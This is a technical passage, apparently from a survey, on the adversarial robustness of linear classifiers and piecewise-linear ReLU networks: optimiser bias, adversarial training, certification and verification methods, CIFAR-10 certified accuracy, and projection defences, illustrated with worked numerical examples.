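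The loss alone does not determine the direction of w, so it depends on the type of step. A steepest descent method measures the size of a step in some norm and takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. Faghri and colleagues start from Gunasekar and colleagues' proof that, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, the smallest signed score divided by the norm of w converges to its largest possible value. The norm of w here is the same norm that measures the steps. From this result and the exact test, we can work out which adversary each optimiser protects against.

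| Optimiser | What one step changes | Norm of w it keeps small | Adversary it protects against | L-infinity radius in the two-point example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | every weight, in proportion to its gradient | L2 | L2 | 0.183 |
| Coordinate descent | only the weight with the largest gradient | L1 | L-infinity | 1 |
| Sign descent | every weight, by the same amount | L-infinity | L1 | 0.109 |

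In the two-point example, the label times the input is a for both points, so both push the weights in the same direction. Gradient descent from zero therefore always moves along a and ends with w = a. Coordinate descent always picks the first coordinate, whose gradient is ten times as large as the others, and ends with w = (1, 0, …, 0). Sign descent raises all 100 weights equally. With every weight at 1, the score of a is 10.9 and the L1 norm of the weights is 100, which gives the radius of 0.109.

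Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount. This gives the L-infinity adversary the most weights to exploit, and sign descent has the smallest radius of the three methods. It can be mistaken for the natural defence because the worst L-infinity attack also moves every input coordinate by the same amount.

In the synthetic-data experiments mentioned earlier, Faghri and colleagues drew between about three and 100 points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and labelled them with a random hyperplane. They ran each optimiser for 10,000 steps with tuned learning rates and three random seeds, and compared the results with the exact solution from a convex optimisation program. For each adversary, the predicted optimiser produced the most robust classifier. Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the exact solution because it converges more slowly than gradient descent.

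An engineer can also choose the norm explicitly by adding a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. As λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the optimal weights approaches an L-infinity max-margin classifier. In the two-point example with the average exponential loss, every λ between 0 and 1 gives the direction (1, 0, …, 0). In the experiments, training with a small enough penalty reached the maximum radius, which did not have to be known in advance, but rounding errors ruled out extremely small penalties.

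The way a model stores its weights also affects which margin training finds. A two-layer linear convolutional network computes a linear score, but gradient descent on its layers favours weights whose Fourier coefficients have a small L1 norm. Faghri and colleagues show that this protects against perturbations whose amplitude is limited at each frequency rather than at each pixel.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study a simpler case, the diagonal network. Each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and gradient descent updates u and v. If one member of each pair is zero, the squares add up to ‖w‖₁, so a small Euclidean norm in u and v means a small L1 norm in w. The network can represent the same classifiers as a linear model trained directly on w, but gradient descent now favours sparse ones.

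### Adversarial training of a linear model

Adversarial training replaces each training point with its worst perturbed version before every step. Call the perturbation size used in training c, to keep it apart from the budget ε of the eventual adversary. For a linear model the worst case is already known: it lowers every signed score by c‖w‖₁. The exponential loss becomes

Σ exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁), summed over the training points.

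The factor exp(c‖w‖₁) is the same for every point, so it comes out of the sum. Taking logarithms gives

ln(adversarial loss) = ln(clean loss) + c‖w‖₁.

For this loss, adversarial training therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on the logarithm of the clean loss. (With the logistic loss, the term stays inside each summand, but the behaviour for large scores is the same.)

The outcome of training depends on whether c is below γ, the largest training radius that any linear classifier can reach. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes both cases. If c exceeds γ, no direction separates the perturbed data, and the loss has its minimum at a finite w. In the two-point example γ is 1, and for c above 1 the minimum is at w = 0, which gives every input a score of 0.

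If c is below γ, the loss can again approach zero, along every direction whose training radius is greater than c. The adversarial loss therefore rules out the fragile directions but doesn't rank the remaining ones. Gradient descent chooses among them by its usual Euclidean preference. Li and colleagues prove that its direction converges to the one that maximises

(smallest signed score − c‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

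This is the ordinary support vector machine applied to cubes of radius c instead of points. Its training radius is at least c, but it need not be the L-infinity max-margin classifier, which it approaches only as c rises to γ.

In the two-point example, the limit has a closed form. All entries of a are positive, so the best weights are never negative and the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(aᵢ − c). A coordinate with aᵢ ≤ c cannot raise this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the other coordinates, the best weight is proportional to aᵢ − c. This is soft-thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by c and stops at zero.

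| Training perturbation c | Weak weight ÷ strong weight | L-infinity radius | Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.183 | 1.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.082 | 0.199 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.245 | 1.35 |
| 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.531 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 or more, but below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With c = 0.05, the weights are 0.95 on the strong coordinate and 0.05 on each weak one. The score of a is 0.95 + 99 × 0.005 = 1.445 and the L1 norm is 5.9, so the radius is 0.245, almost five times the perturbation used in training. Most of the possible gain comes only when c gets close to 0.1, because even small weights add up over 99 coordinates.

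With many training points, the conditions that Li and colleagues derive for the limit lead to the same operation, which multiplies each point by its label, takes a suitable weighted average of the points nearest the boundary, and soft-thresholds the average by c. A coordinate gets a nonzero weight only if its average is larger in absolute value than c, the most the adversary can change it.

The direction that adversarial training finds depends on the shape of the perturbation set and on the optimizer. Euclidean perturbations of size c lower the score by c‖w‖₂, which is the same for all weight vectors of a given length, so adversarial training with gradient descent ends in the same direction as ordinary training. L-infinity perturbations change that direction because they lower the score more for spread-out weights than for concentrated ones of the same length. Coordinate descent ends in the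 same direction with or without L-infinity perturbations. Tsilivis and colleagues show that steepest descent on the adversarial loss finds the smallest weights, measured in the norm that defines the descent, that classify all the perturbed points correctly. Coordinate descent is steepest descent in the L1 norm, so it finds an L-infinity max-margin classifier for every c below γ.

Anyone who uses gradient descent therefore has to choose c carefully. In the experiments of Faghri and colleagues, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when they supplied the best radius, which a user would have to find by training several models. The choice is easier in the two-point example, where any c from 0.1 up to 1 works.

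Perturbation sizes can also differ between training points, for example when some measurements come from a less reliable source. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, define a robust max-margin classifier for this case under Euclidean perturbations. It minimises ‖w‖₂ while requiring y w·x ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖₂ for point i, so points with larger εᵢ must lie farther from the boundary. If all the εᵢ are equal, it has the same direction as the ordinary max-margin classifier. Salehi and Hassibi simulated 100 training points in 40 dimensions and perturbed 40% of them. The robust and ordinary classifiers performed alike when the perturbations were small, but the robust one made fewer errors on new data when they were large.

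### How quickly the weights get there

All of these results describe the limit of infinitely many training steps, which actual training never reaches. Ordinary gradient descent approaches its limit very slowly because the gradient shrinks as the scores grow, and its weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Adversarial training can make the weights approach their limiting direction faster. Li and colleagues study Euclidean perturbations, for which this direction is the same with or without the adversary. The part of w outside the limiting direction stays bounded, so w points closer to that direction as ‖w‖₂ grows. The adversary subtracts c‖w‖₂ from every score, which keeps the loss high until the weights have grown much further. If c is close to the best margin and chosen to suit the number of steps T, the error in direction (one minus the cosine of the angle) falls roughly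 like 1/√T, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the margin. Gradient descent on adversarial examples needs polynomially many steps to reach a given margin, while ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. This result depends on the gradient steps, because a learner that instead picks an arbitrary classifier fitting every adversarial example so far may also need exponentially many rounds. This analysis, too, covers only Euclidean perturbations.

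The L-infinity case is harder because the L1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Li and colleagues proved convergence for step sizes that shrink exponentially as the dimension grows, which makes them too small to use in practice. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove that restriction by proving that gradient descent on adversarial logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction of the cubes for any constant step size. After t steps, the distance from that direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier bound.

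No better rate is possible in general. Feng and Paudice give an example with two positive points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and c = ¼, where the limit is (1, 0). The point (½, ½) keeps adding a little to the second weight, which grows like ln ln t while the first weight grows like ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first goes to zero, but if the leading term is a good approximation, it is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

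In ordinary logistic regression, a large step size can make the loss jump around at first, but the loss eventually falls steadily, and a well-chosen large step speeds up training. Feng and Paudice also show that neither the steady fall nor the speedup is guaranteed in adversarial training. For every number of steps T above 64/c, with c below 2, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on c, whatever the step size. If training continues forever on that data set, the loss rises infinitely often.

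Their data set closely resembles the two-point example. Its single point has a first coordinate of 2 and a huge number of tiny coordinates, each smaller than c. The ideal weight on each tiny coordinate is zero, but gradient descent keeps stepping over it. One step pushes a slightly positive weight below zero, and the next pushes it back up. These overshoots happen on all the tiny coordinates at once, and each adds to ‖w‖₁.

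The same thing happens in 100 dimensions. Suppose adversarial logistic regression is trained on the two-point example with c = 0.5, a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over the two points. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.89 after one step and to about 16.7 after two. The weak weights go from 0 to 0.05 to −0.29, although the strong weight grows at both steps.

This is a weakness of plain gradient descent, but the lower bound for T steps needs data with 16T⁴ tiny coordinates, which is 1.6 billion for 100 steps. On any fixed data set that allows a radius above c, Feng and Paudice's convergence theorem implies that the loss eventually falls roughly like 1/t. The lower bound rules out a single rate for all data sets, but it is no reason to expect failure on a problem with a few hundred features. An optimiser that sets small weights exactly to zero, as methods for L1 penalties commonly do, would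 avoid the overshoot.

### From the training set to new data

A large margin on the training set protects the training points but does not necessarily protect new ones. Faghri and colleagues found the largest differences in training radius between optimisers when there were about three points in 100 dimensions. With so few points, the weights of the Euclidean solution are close to a sum of the points, each multiplied by its label. A rough calculation puts the cosine of the angle between this vector and the true weights at about 0.14, which corresponds to 54% accuracy on new data, barely better than chance despite the wide training margin.

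The standard tool for this problem is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a family can match random labels on a sample. A family that matches random labels well can also fit accidents of the training set, so its training performance is a poor guide. Yin and colleagues, and later Awasthi and colleagues, extended this measure to adversarial perturbations of linear classifiers. Tsilivis and colleagues restate the result. For m training points and an L-infinity budget ε, the adversary adds at most

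- εW/(2√m) for the family of classifiers with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W;
- εW√d/(2√m) for the family with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W.

The √d appears because a weight vector with Euclidean norm W can have an L1 norm as large as W√d. In 10,000 dimensions, this term is 100 times larger for the Euclidean family at the same W. Offsetting this takes 10,000 times as many training points, because the bound shrinks only as 1/√m.

Yin et al. and Awasthi et al. concluded that training should keep the L1 norm small when the adversary is L-infinity. Tsilivis et al. object that the two families need different values of W. If the true weights are spread over all d coordinates, their L1 norm is about √d times their Euclidean norm, and the apparent advantage of the L1 family disappears. They therefore compare bounds for problems in which some weight vector classifies every input correctly despite the perturbations. A sparse vector here has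 about k sizeable entries, a dense one has about d, and no entry is large. The bounds below omit constants and the common factor 1/√m.

| True weights | Inputs | L1 family | L2 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

Robustness makes the most difference when the weights and the inputs are both sparse. Without an adversary, the two bounds differ only by the logarithmic factor, but the L2 bound rises much faster as ε grows. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the L1 bound is about 30 + 10ε and the L2 bound is about 10 + 316ε, so they cross near ε = 0.07. The omitted constants would shift that crossing point.

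Dense weights with sparse inputs favour the L2 family even against an L-infinity adversary, so a small L1 norm is not always the right aim. This exception applies only when ε is small. A sparse input has a score of at most about k, and the adversary can lower it by about εd. Since we assume the true classifier withstands the adversary, ε must be below roughly k/d, which is 0.001 in the same numerical example.

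Such bounds can be far above the actual error, so the comparison needs experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. All the optimisers had similar gaps without perturbations, but with L-infinity perturbations the gap was larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent or gradient descent on a diagonal network. They also report evidence from deep image classifiers that the choice of optimiser affects robustness more as the perturbations grow. That agrees with the linear theory, although the bounds don't apply to those networks.

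### Overlapping classes

Real classes often overlap, and then no classifier has a positive margin on all possible inputs. Gaussian classes allow an exact answer in this situation. Let the positive class have mean μ, the negative class mean −μ, and let every coordinate carry independent noise with standard deviation σ. After the worst perturbation, the signed score of a random input has mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The robust error, meaning the share of inputs that an adversary with budget ε can get misclassified, is therefore smallest when

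(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂

is largest. Adversarial training on the two-point example maximises the same expression, with a in place of μ and c in place of ε. The best linear classifier for these classes is thus the mean μ soft-thresholded by ε.

The table applies this to noisy copies of the two points, with μ = a and σ = 0.5.

| Weights | Error at ε = 0 | Robust error at ε = 0.05 | Robust error at ε = 0.2 |
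|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.24% | 2.0% | 61% |
| a soft-thresholded by 0.05 | 0.35% | 1.6% | 31% |
| (1, 0, …, 0) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Each classifier is best at the perturbation budget that matches its threshold. The L-infinity max-margin classifier has by far the largest radius around the two class means, yet it makes the most errors of the three at ε = 0.05. At that budget, the weak coordinates still carry more evidence than the adversary can remove, and they average out noise. Maximising the radius is the right aim only if the budget is large enough to cancel the evidence in those coordinates.

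A learner also has to estimate μ. Suppose it multiplies 25 training points by their labels, averages them and soft-thresholds the result by 0.2. The noise in each averaged coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the weak coordinates. About 16 of the 99 weak coordinates exceed the threshold by chance and get nonzero weights when they should get zero. Each of these weights is small, but together they cut the typical radius around the class means from 1 to about 0.54 and raise the robust error at ε = 0.2 from 5.5% to roughly 9%.

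## Classifiers made of linear pieces

Many data sets need a nonlinear boundary, and neural networks are the usual way to build one. A large class of networks computes a piecewise linear function, and each piece is a linear classifier. The exact test applies to each piece, but only within the region of input space that the piece covers.

### Linear regions

The simplest such network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes relu(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hidden unit j computes a linear function of the input, pⱼ(x) = uⱼ·x + cⱼ, and applies the ReLU to it. The score is a weighted sum of the results, Σ rⱼ relu(pⱼ(x)), plus a constant.

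A unit is on if pⱼ(x) is positive and off if it is negative. As long as no unit switches, the units that are off contribute nothing and the others behave linearly, so the score is affine (linear plus a constant) in the input. Its weight vector is Σ rⱼuⱼ, summed over the units that are on.

The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Each unit confines the region to one side of the hyperplane pⱼ(x) = 0, so the region is a polyhedron with at most one face per hidden unit. Deeper networks have the same structure, because a fixed pattern in the earlier layers makes every later unit an affine function of the input. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows that one forward pass is enough to compute the local weights and all the faces.

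### A certificate from one region

Two distances matter for a correctly classified input x. The distance to the local decision hyperplane, d_D, is the radius that the exact test for several classes gives with the weights and biases of the local piece. The distance to the edge of the region is

d_B = the smallest value of |pⱼ(x)| / ‖weights of pⱼ‖₁ over all hidden units j.

Both d_B and d_D use the L1 norm, as in the exact test, and the smaller is a certified radius. If d_D is smaller, the nearest point of the decision hyperplane lies inside the region, where the affine formula holds, so the certificate equals the robust radius. If d_B is smaller, the label cannot change before the input leaves the region, but the formula does not determine the label outside it. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) also derives lower bounds from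 the polyhedron around an input.

A network with one input and one hidden unit shows both cases of error. Let

f(x) = x − relu(4.5 − 3x),

with positive scores for the positive class, and take the input x = 2. The hidden unit computes 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 and is off, so the score is 2 and the local piece is f(x) = x. Extended indefinitely, this piece would reach zero at x = 0, which predicts a radius of 2. But the hidden unit switches on at x = 1.5, so d_B is 0.5, and that is the certificate. Below 1.5 the score is 4x − 4.5, which falls four times as fast and reaches zero at x = 1.125. The robust radius is therefore 0.875.

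Extending the local piece overstates the radius because the slope gets steeper outside the region, while the certificate understates it because the score is still 1.5 when the input reaches the region's edge. There is no limit to how far the certificate can fall below the true radius. If the minus sign in f becomes a plus, the score never falls below 1.5 and no perturbation changes the predicted class, but the local prediction is still 2 and the certificate is still 0.5.

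The mistake can be much larger in high dimensions. For the two-point example, consider a network with the score

x₁ − relu(−(x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)).

At the point a, the weak coordinates add up to 9.9, so the hidden unit is off and the local piece is x₁. That piece is the L-infinity max-margin classifier, with a predicted radius of 1. But the edge of the region is at distance 9.9/99 = 0.1. Beyond it, the score becomes the sum of all 100 coordinates, and a perturbation of size 0.109 can bring it to zero. The certificate of 0.1 is nearly exact here, while the local prediction is about nine times too large.

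Common attacks fail on this network for the same reason. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the cube and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.2, a random start changes the sum of the weak coordinates by about 1.15 (one standard deviation), far less than the 9.9 needed to switch the unit on. While the unit is off, the gradient for those coordinates is zero, so the attack never moves them and the input wrongly appears robust.

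### Enlarging the regions

The distance d_B is a minimum over all hidden units, so it tends to be small in a large network. Croce and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves regions too small for useful guarantees. They added a penalty to the training loss for each training point:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D counts as negative for a misclassified point. The penalty is zero once both distances reach their targets. In practice, it is averaged over several of the nearest hyperplanes, and that number is gradually reduced during training.

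The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, converted from error rates to accuracies. The last two columns cover the first 1,000 test images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Region penalty | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
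| Region penalty and adversarial | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Convex relaxation | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

These figures are now out of date, but the pattern has lasted. Adversarial training produced a network that withstood attacks on nearly half the images, but the verifiers could prove it robust on only a quarter of those. The region penalty closed most of this gap but lowered clean accuracy.

The certified figures come from stronger verifiers than the region certificate, so the penalty helped indirectly. Each face of a region marks where a unit switches, so pushing the faces away leaves fewer units that can switch within the budget. An exact solver spends most of its time on such units. On 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinarily trained network and settled about 1% of the digits. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least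 99.3%.

In a Euclidean comparison on MNIST, networks trained with only the penalty's d_D term, which pushes away the decision boundary, had an average certified radius of 0.35. Adding the region term raised it to 0.69, while the average upper bound on the radius stayed at 1.69.

For some networks, the region certificate also gives the exact radius, which can be used to check attacks. On a fully connected network for German traffic signs, Croce and colleagues obtained the exact Euclidean radius for almost every test image. Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated it by at least 10% on 18.5% of the test set. But on convolutional networks, Croce and colleagues could obtain the exact radius for at most 0.09% of images. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *MMA Training* that enlarging regions had so far improved robustness only against small perturbations. They instead search for the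 shortest successful perturbation and lower the loss there, which works across regions but gives no proof of robustness.

### Looking across regions

A stronger certificate must account for every region the cube touches. An exact verifier does this by treating each hidden unit as either on or off. Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1, and once all these variables are fixed, the remaining problem is linear.

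Only units that can switch within the budget need such a variable. For f at x = 2 and ε = 0.8, the hidden unit's input ranges from −3.9 to 0.9, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. With the unit off, x lies between 1.5 and 2.8 and the lowest score is 1.5. With the unit on, x lies between 1.2 and 1.5 and the lowest score is 0.3. Both scores are positive, which proves that x = 2 is safe at this budget. At ε = 0.9, the second case includes x = 1.1, where the score is −0.1, so the verifier finds an attack.

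With k switchable units there can be 2ᵏ cases, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that several kinds of robust training leave a significant fraction of units provably unable to switch. That fraction shrinks as ε grows, so a network that is easy to verify at the ε used in training can be much harder to verify at a slightly larger ε.

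A convex relaxation avoids the split by replacing the graph of the ReLU with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its endpoints, which allows the unit to output more than it really can. For ε = 0.8, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.45 at x = 2, where the true output is 0. The resulting bound is valid, and a linear program finds it in polynomial time, but the slack can accumulate over many units and layers. Modern verifiers combine splitting and relaxation in branch-and-bound, which computes a relaxed bound, splits on a unit if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats.

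Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes even less computation, about as much as two forward passes. It passes a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network, layer by layer. Its bounds are looser because it doesn't track how different units depend on the same input. A small network with the score 1 + x₁ − x₂ − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.2) shows the effect at the origin. The direct terms are lowest when x₁ is low, but the hidden unit lowers the score most when x₁ is high. IBP's lower bound on the score combines these two cases, even though no single input has both values of x₁.

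A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the score can change. For an L-infinity adversary, the relevant constant L is the largest L1 norm of the local weights in any region, and the robust radius is at least the score divided by L. For a linear classifier, this bound reduces to the exact test. The table compares the certificates on the three small networks.

| Network and input | Robust radius | Local piece extended | Region certificate | IBP | Triangle relaxation | Lipschitz bound |
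|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, x = 2 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 100 inputs, point a | 0.109 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| Two inputs, origin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.5 |

The Lipschitz bound is exact for the two-input network but ten times too small for the 100-input one, because it assumes the score falls at the network's steepest slope from the first step. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu and Yu, uses a local version taken from Hein and Andriushchenko. This version sets L to the steepest slope within distance r of the input and certifies the smaller of score/L and r. With r = 0.1, it recovers the certificate of 0.1 for the 100-input network.

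Finding L for a large network is the difficult part. Multiplying a separate bound for each layer is fast, but *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that such layerwise bounds are typically many orders of magnitude worse than its convex relaxation. Wu and Yu instead estimate L from the gradients at 51,200 random points. Their estimate is reasonable for studying trends, but it is not a certificate because a sample can miss the steepest region. Converting a Euclidean Lipschitz bound to L-infinity distance weakens it by the usual factor of √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a certified Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 4.6/255.

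### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Even current verifiers can do little with a network that was not trained for verification. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, examined an adversarially trained network at ε = 2/255 that kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Branch-and-bound, limited to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. This result mostly reflects how hard the network is to analyse, and does not show that the other images are vulnerable.

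Certified training therefore puts a verifier's bound into the training loss. Loose interval bounds (IBP) work better for this than most tighter relaxations, apparently because they give a smoother loss. In De Palma's comparison at 2/255, training on IBP alone reaches 56.2% certified accuracy, against 54.0% for a method that adds a tighter linear relaxation. The most successful recent methods for ReLU networks combine the interval loss with the loss on attacked images and use tighter bounds only for verification after training.

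MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of those two losses. De Palma's CC-Dist also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the network's output on an attacked image to match the teacher's output on the clean one, and adds the interval loss. SortNet is an older design without ReLUs. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so no output can change by more than the largest change in any pixel, and an input is safe whenever the top score exceeds the next by more than 2ε.

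| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT (June 2026) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CC-Dist (February 2026) | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

In the figures that Melis and colleagues compiled, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 and SortNet has the highest at 8/255. De Palma notes that extra generated training data can raise SortNet's result.

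The top three ReLU methods differ too little to rank with confidence. Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.1% at 8/255, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, it reached 59.8% at 2/255, though they acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap. De Palma also reports tuning on the evaluation images, as is customary in this field, which probably makes the published figures somewhat too high.

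Verification is also slow. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on the CIFAR-10 test set at radius 2/255 takes about 30 hours, compared with four and a half hours to train it.

At 8/255, better verification could add little to the certified accuracy of these networks, because AutoAttack leaves AD-CERT with 36.7% accuracy, less than a point above the certified figure. Training the network to be verifiable loses more accuracy. Its teacher, which Melis and colleagues could not verify, has 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under attack. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size, and the half-point gain over IBP alone is consistent with this.

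## What a projection step does to a robustness guarantee

Certified training makes the classifier itself robust, whereas a projection step changes only the classifier's input. It replaces each input with a point in a chosen set, usually the nearest one. The set might be a subspace that contains most of the variation in the training images. If clean images lie near this set and an adversary's perturbation points mostly away from it, the projection should remove most of the perturbation. Whether it does so for L-infinity perturbations depends on how it chooses the point, and a projection that increases the Euclidean margin can shrink the L-infinity margin.

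### Effective weights

A linear projection replaces x by Px, where P is a matrix and projecting a second time changes nothing. The score becomes

w·(Px) + b = (Pᵀw)·x + b,

where Pᵀ is the transpose of P. The combination is again a linear classifier, with effective weights Pᵀw acting on the original input. The exact test gives its robust radius:

robust radius = y(w·Px + b) / ‖Pᵀw‖₁.

An orthogonal projection sends each input to the nearest point of a subspace in Euclidean distance. Its matrix P is symmetric, so the effective weights are Pw, the part of w that lies in the subspace. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖Pw‖₂ cannot exceed ‖w‖₂. An input in the subspace keeps its score, so its Euclidean distance to the boundary cannot fall, although the L1 norm of the weights can rise.

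In the two-point example, projecting the classifier w = (1, 0, …, 0) onto the subspace spanned by a gives a/1.99 and leaves the score of a at 1. The Euclidean norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71, which raises the Euclidean radius from 1 to 1.41. Their L1 norm rises from 1 to 5.48, which cuts the L-infinity radius from 1 to 0.183.

The classifier doesn't use the 99 weak coordinates, but the projection uses all 100 to decide where on the line an input belongs, so an adversary who shifts the weak coordinates also changes the first coordinate of the projected point. For any w, the effective weights are a multiple of the vector a, so every classifier that correctly labels a has the same radius, 0.183, and training for a large L-infinity margin before adding this projection would not increase it.

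The example is close to the worst case. An orthogonal projection in d dimensions can multiply the L1 norm of the weights by at most (1 + √d)/2, which is 5.5 in 100 dimensions. It is enough to check this for weight vectors with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, because every other weight vector is a linear combination of these. If q is the projection of such a vector, the entry of q in the position of the 1 equals ‖q‖₂², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of the absolute values of the other entries.

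A different linear projection onto the same line gives a much larger L-infinity radius. It maps x to x₁a, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. This map also leaves a and −a unchanged, but the effective weights are now (w·a, 0, …, 0). The radius is therefore 1 for every classifier that labels a correctly, including w = a, whose radius is only 0.183 without the projection.

### Random boundaries

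The Euclidean gain from an orthogonal projection can be large. In *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) add projection steps to an already trained network and compare two margins to explain why this might help. The Euclidean margin is the smallest perturbation, in any direction, that changes the prediction for a data point. The manifold margin is half the shortest distance, measured along the set that contains the data, between two data points with different predictions.

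For data in an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space and a linear classifier with random Gaussian weights, the expected ratio of the Euclidean margin to the manifold margin is provably at most √(r/d), because only about √(r/d) of a random weight vector's length lies in the subspace. Orthogonal projection onto the subspace removes the rest of the vector, which doesn't help separate the data but gives the adversary extra directions to use.

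The result concerns Euclidean distance, but projection usually increases the L-infinity radius of random weights too. Their spread (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) is already close to the maximum, so a projection can't increase it much. In the two-point example, a random classifier that labels point a correctly typically has an L-infinity radius between 0.01 and 0.02. Projecting onto the line raises this radius to 0.183 and lowers the radius of w = (1, 0, …, 0) to the same value.

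Trained weights are not random, though. Each gradient step on a linear model adds multiples of the training points to w. If the weights start at zero and all the training points lie in the subspace, w never leaves it, and an orthogonal projection onto it changes nothing. If the weights start at random values, the part of w outside the subspace keeps its initial value until the projection removes it. That could matter for neural networks, which start from random weights, but the proposition does not cover them.

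### The two-epsilon bound

The map onto a curved set, or onto a set of separate points, is not linear, so there are no effective weights. A simple guarantee still holds if the clean input x lies in the target set S and the map returns a point of S nearest to its input in L-infinity distance.

Let x′ be a perturbed input with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and let p be the point of S that the map returns. Since x is itself a point of S within ε of x′, the nearest point p must also be within ε of x′. By the triangle inequality,

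‖p − x‖∞ ≤ ‖p − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 2ε.

The combination therefore withstands budget ε if the classifier correctly classifies every point of S within L-infinity distance 2ε of x, regardless of how it classifies the rest of the cube.

The projection thus doubles the adversary's reach but confines it to S. Let D be the L-infinity distance from x to the nearest point of S that the classifier gets wrong. The robust radius of the projection and classifier together is at least D/2 by the bound. It is at most D, because the adversary can move x to that misclassified point, which the projection leaves in place. If the classifier alone has robust radius r, then D is at least r, so the projection can reduce the radius by at most half. It is certain to increase the radius only if D is more than 2r.

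In the two-point example with the line as S, every point of S is a multiple ta, and any classifier that labels a correctly is also correct for every t above 0. D is therefore 1, and the bound guarantees a radius of 0.5. The exact radius is slightly larger. Suppose the adversary subtracts ε from every coordinate of a, and the map returns (1 − s)a. The returned point differs from the perturbed input by |s − ε| in the first coordinate and by |ε − 0.1s| in the others. The larger of these is smallest when s = 2ε/1.1, or about 1.82ε. The returned point reaches the origin when s = 1, which happens at ε = 0.55.

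| Map onto the line through a and −a | L-infinity radius with w = a | L-infinity radius with w = (1, 0, …, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.183 | 1 |
| Nearest point in Euclidean distance | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Nearest point in L-infinity distance | 0.55 | 0.55 |
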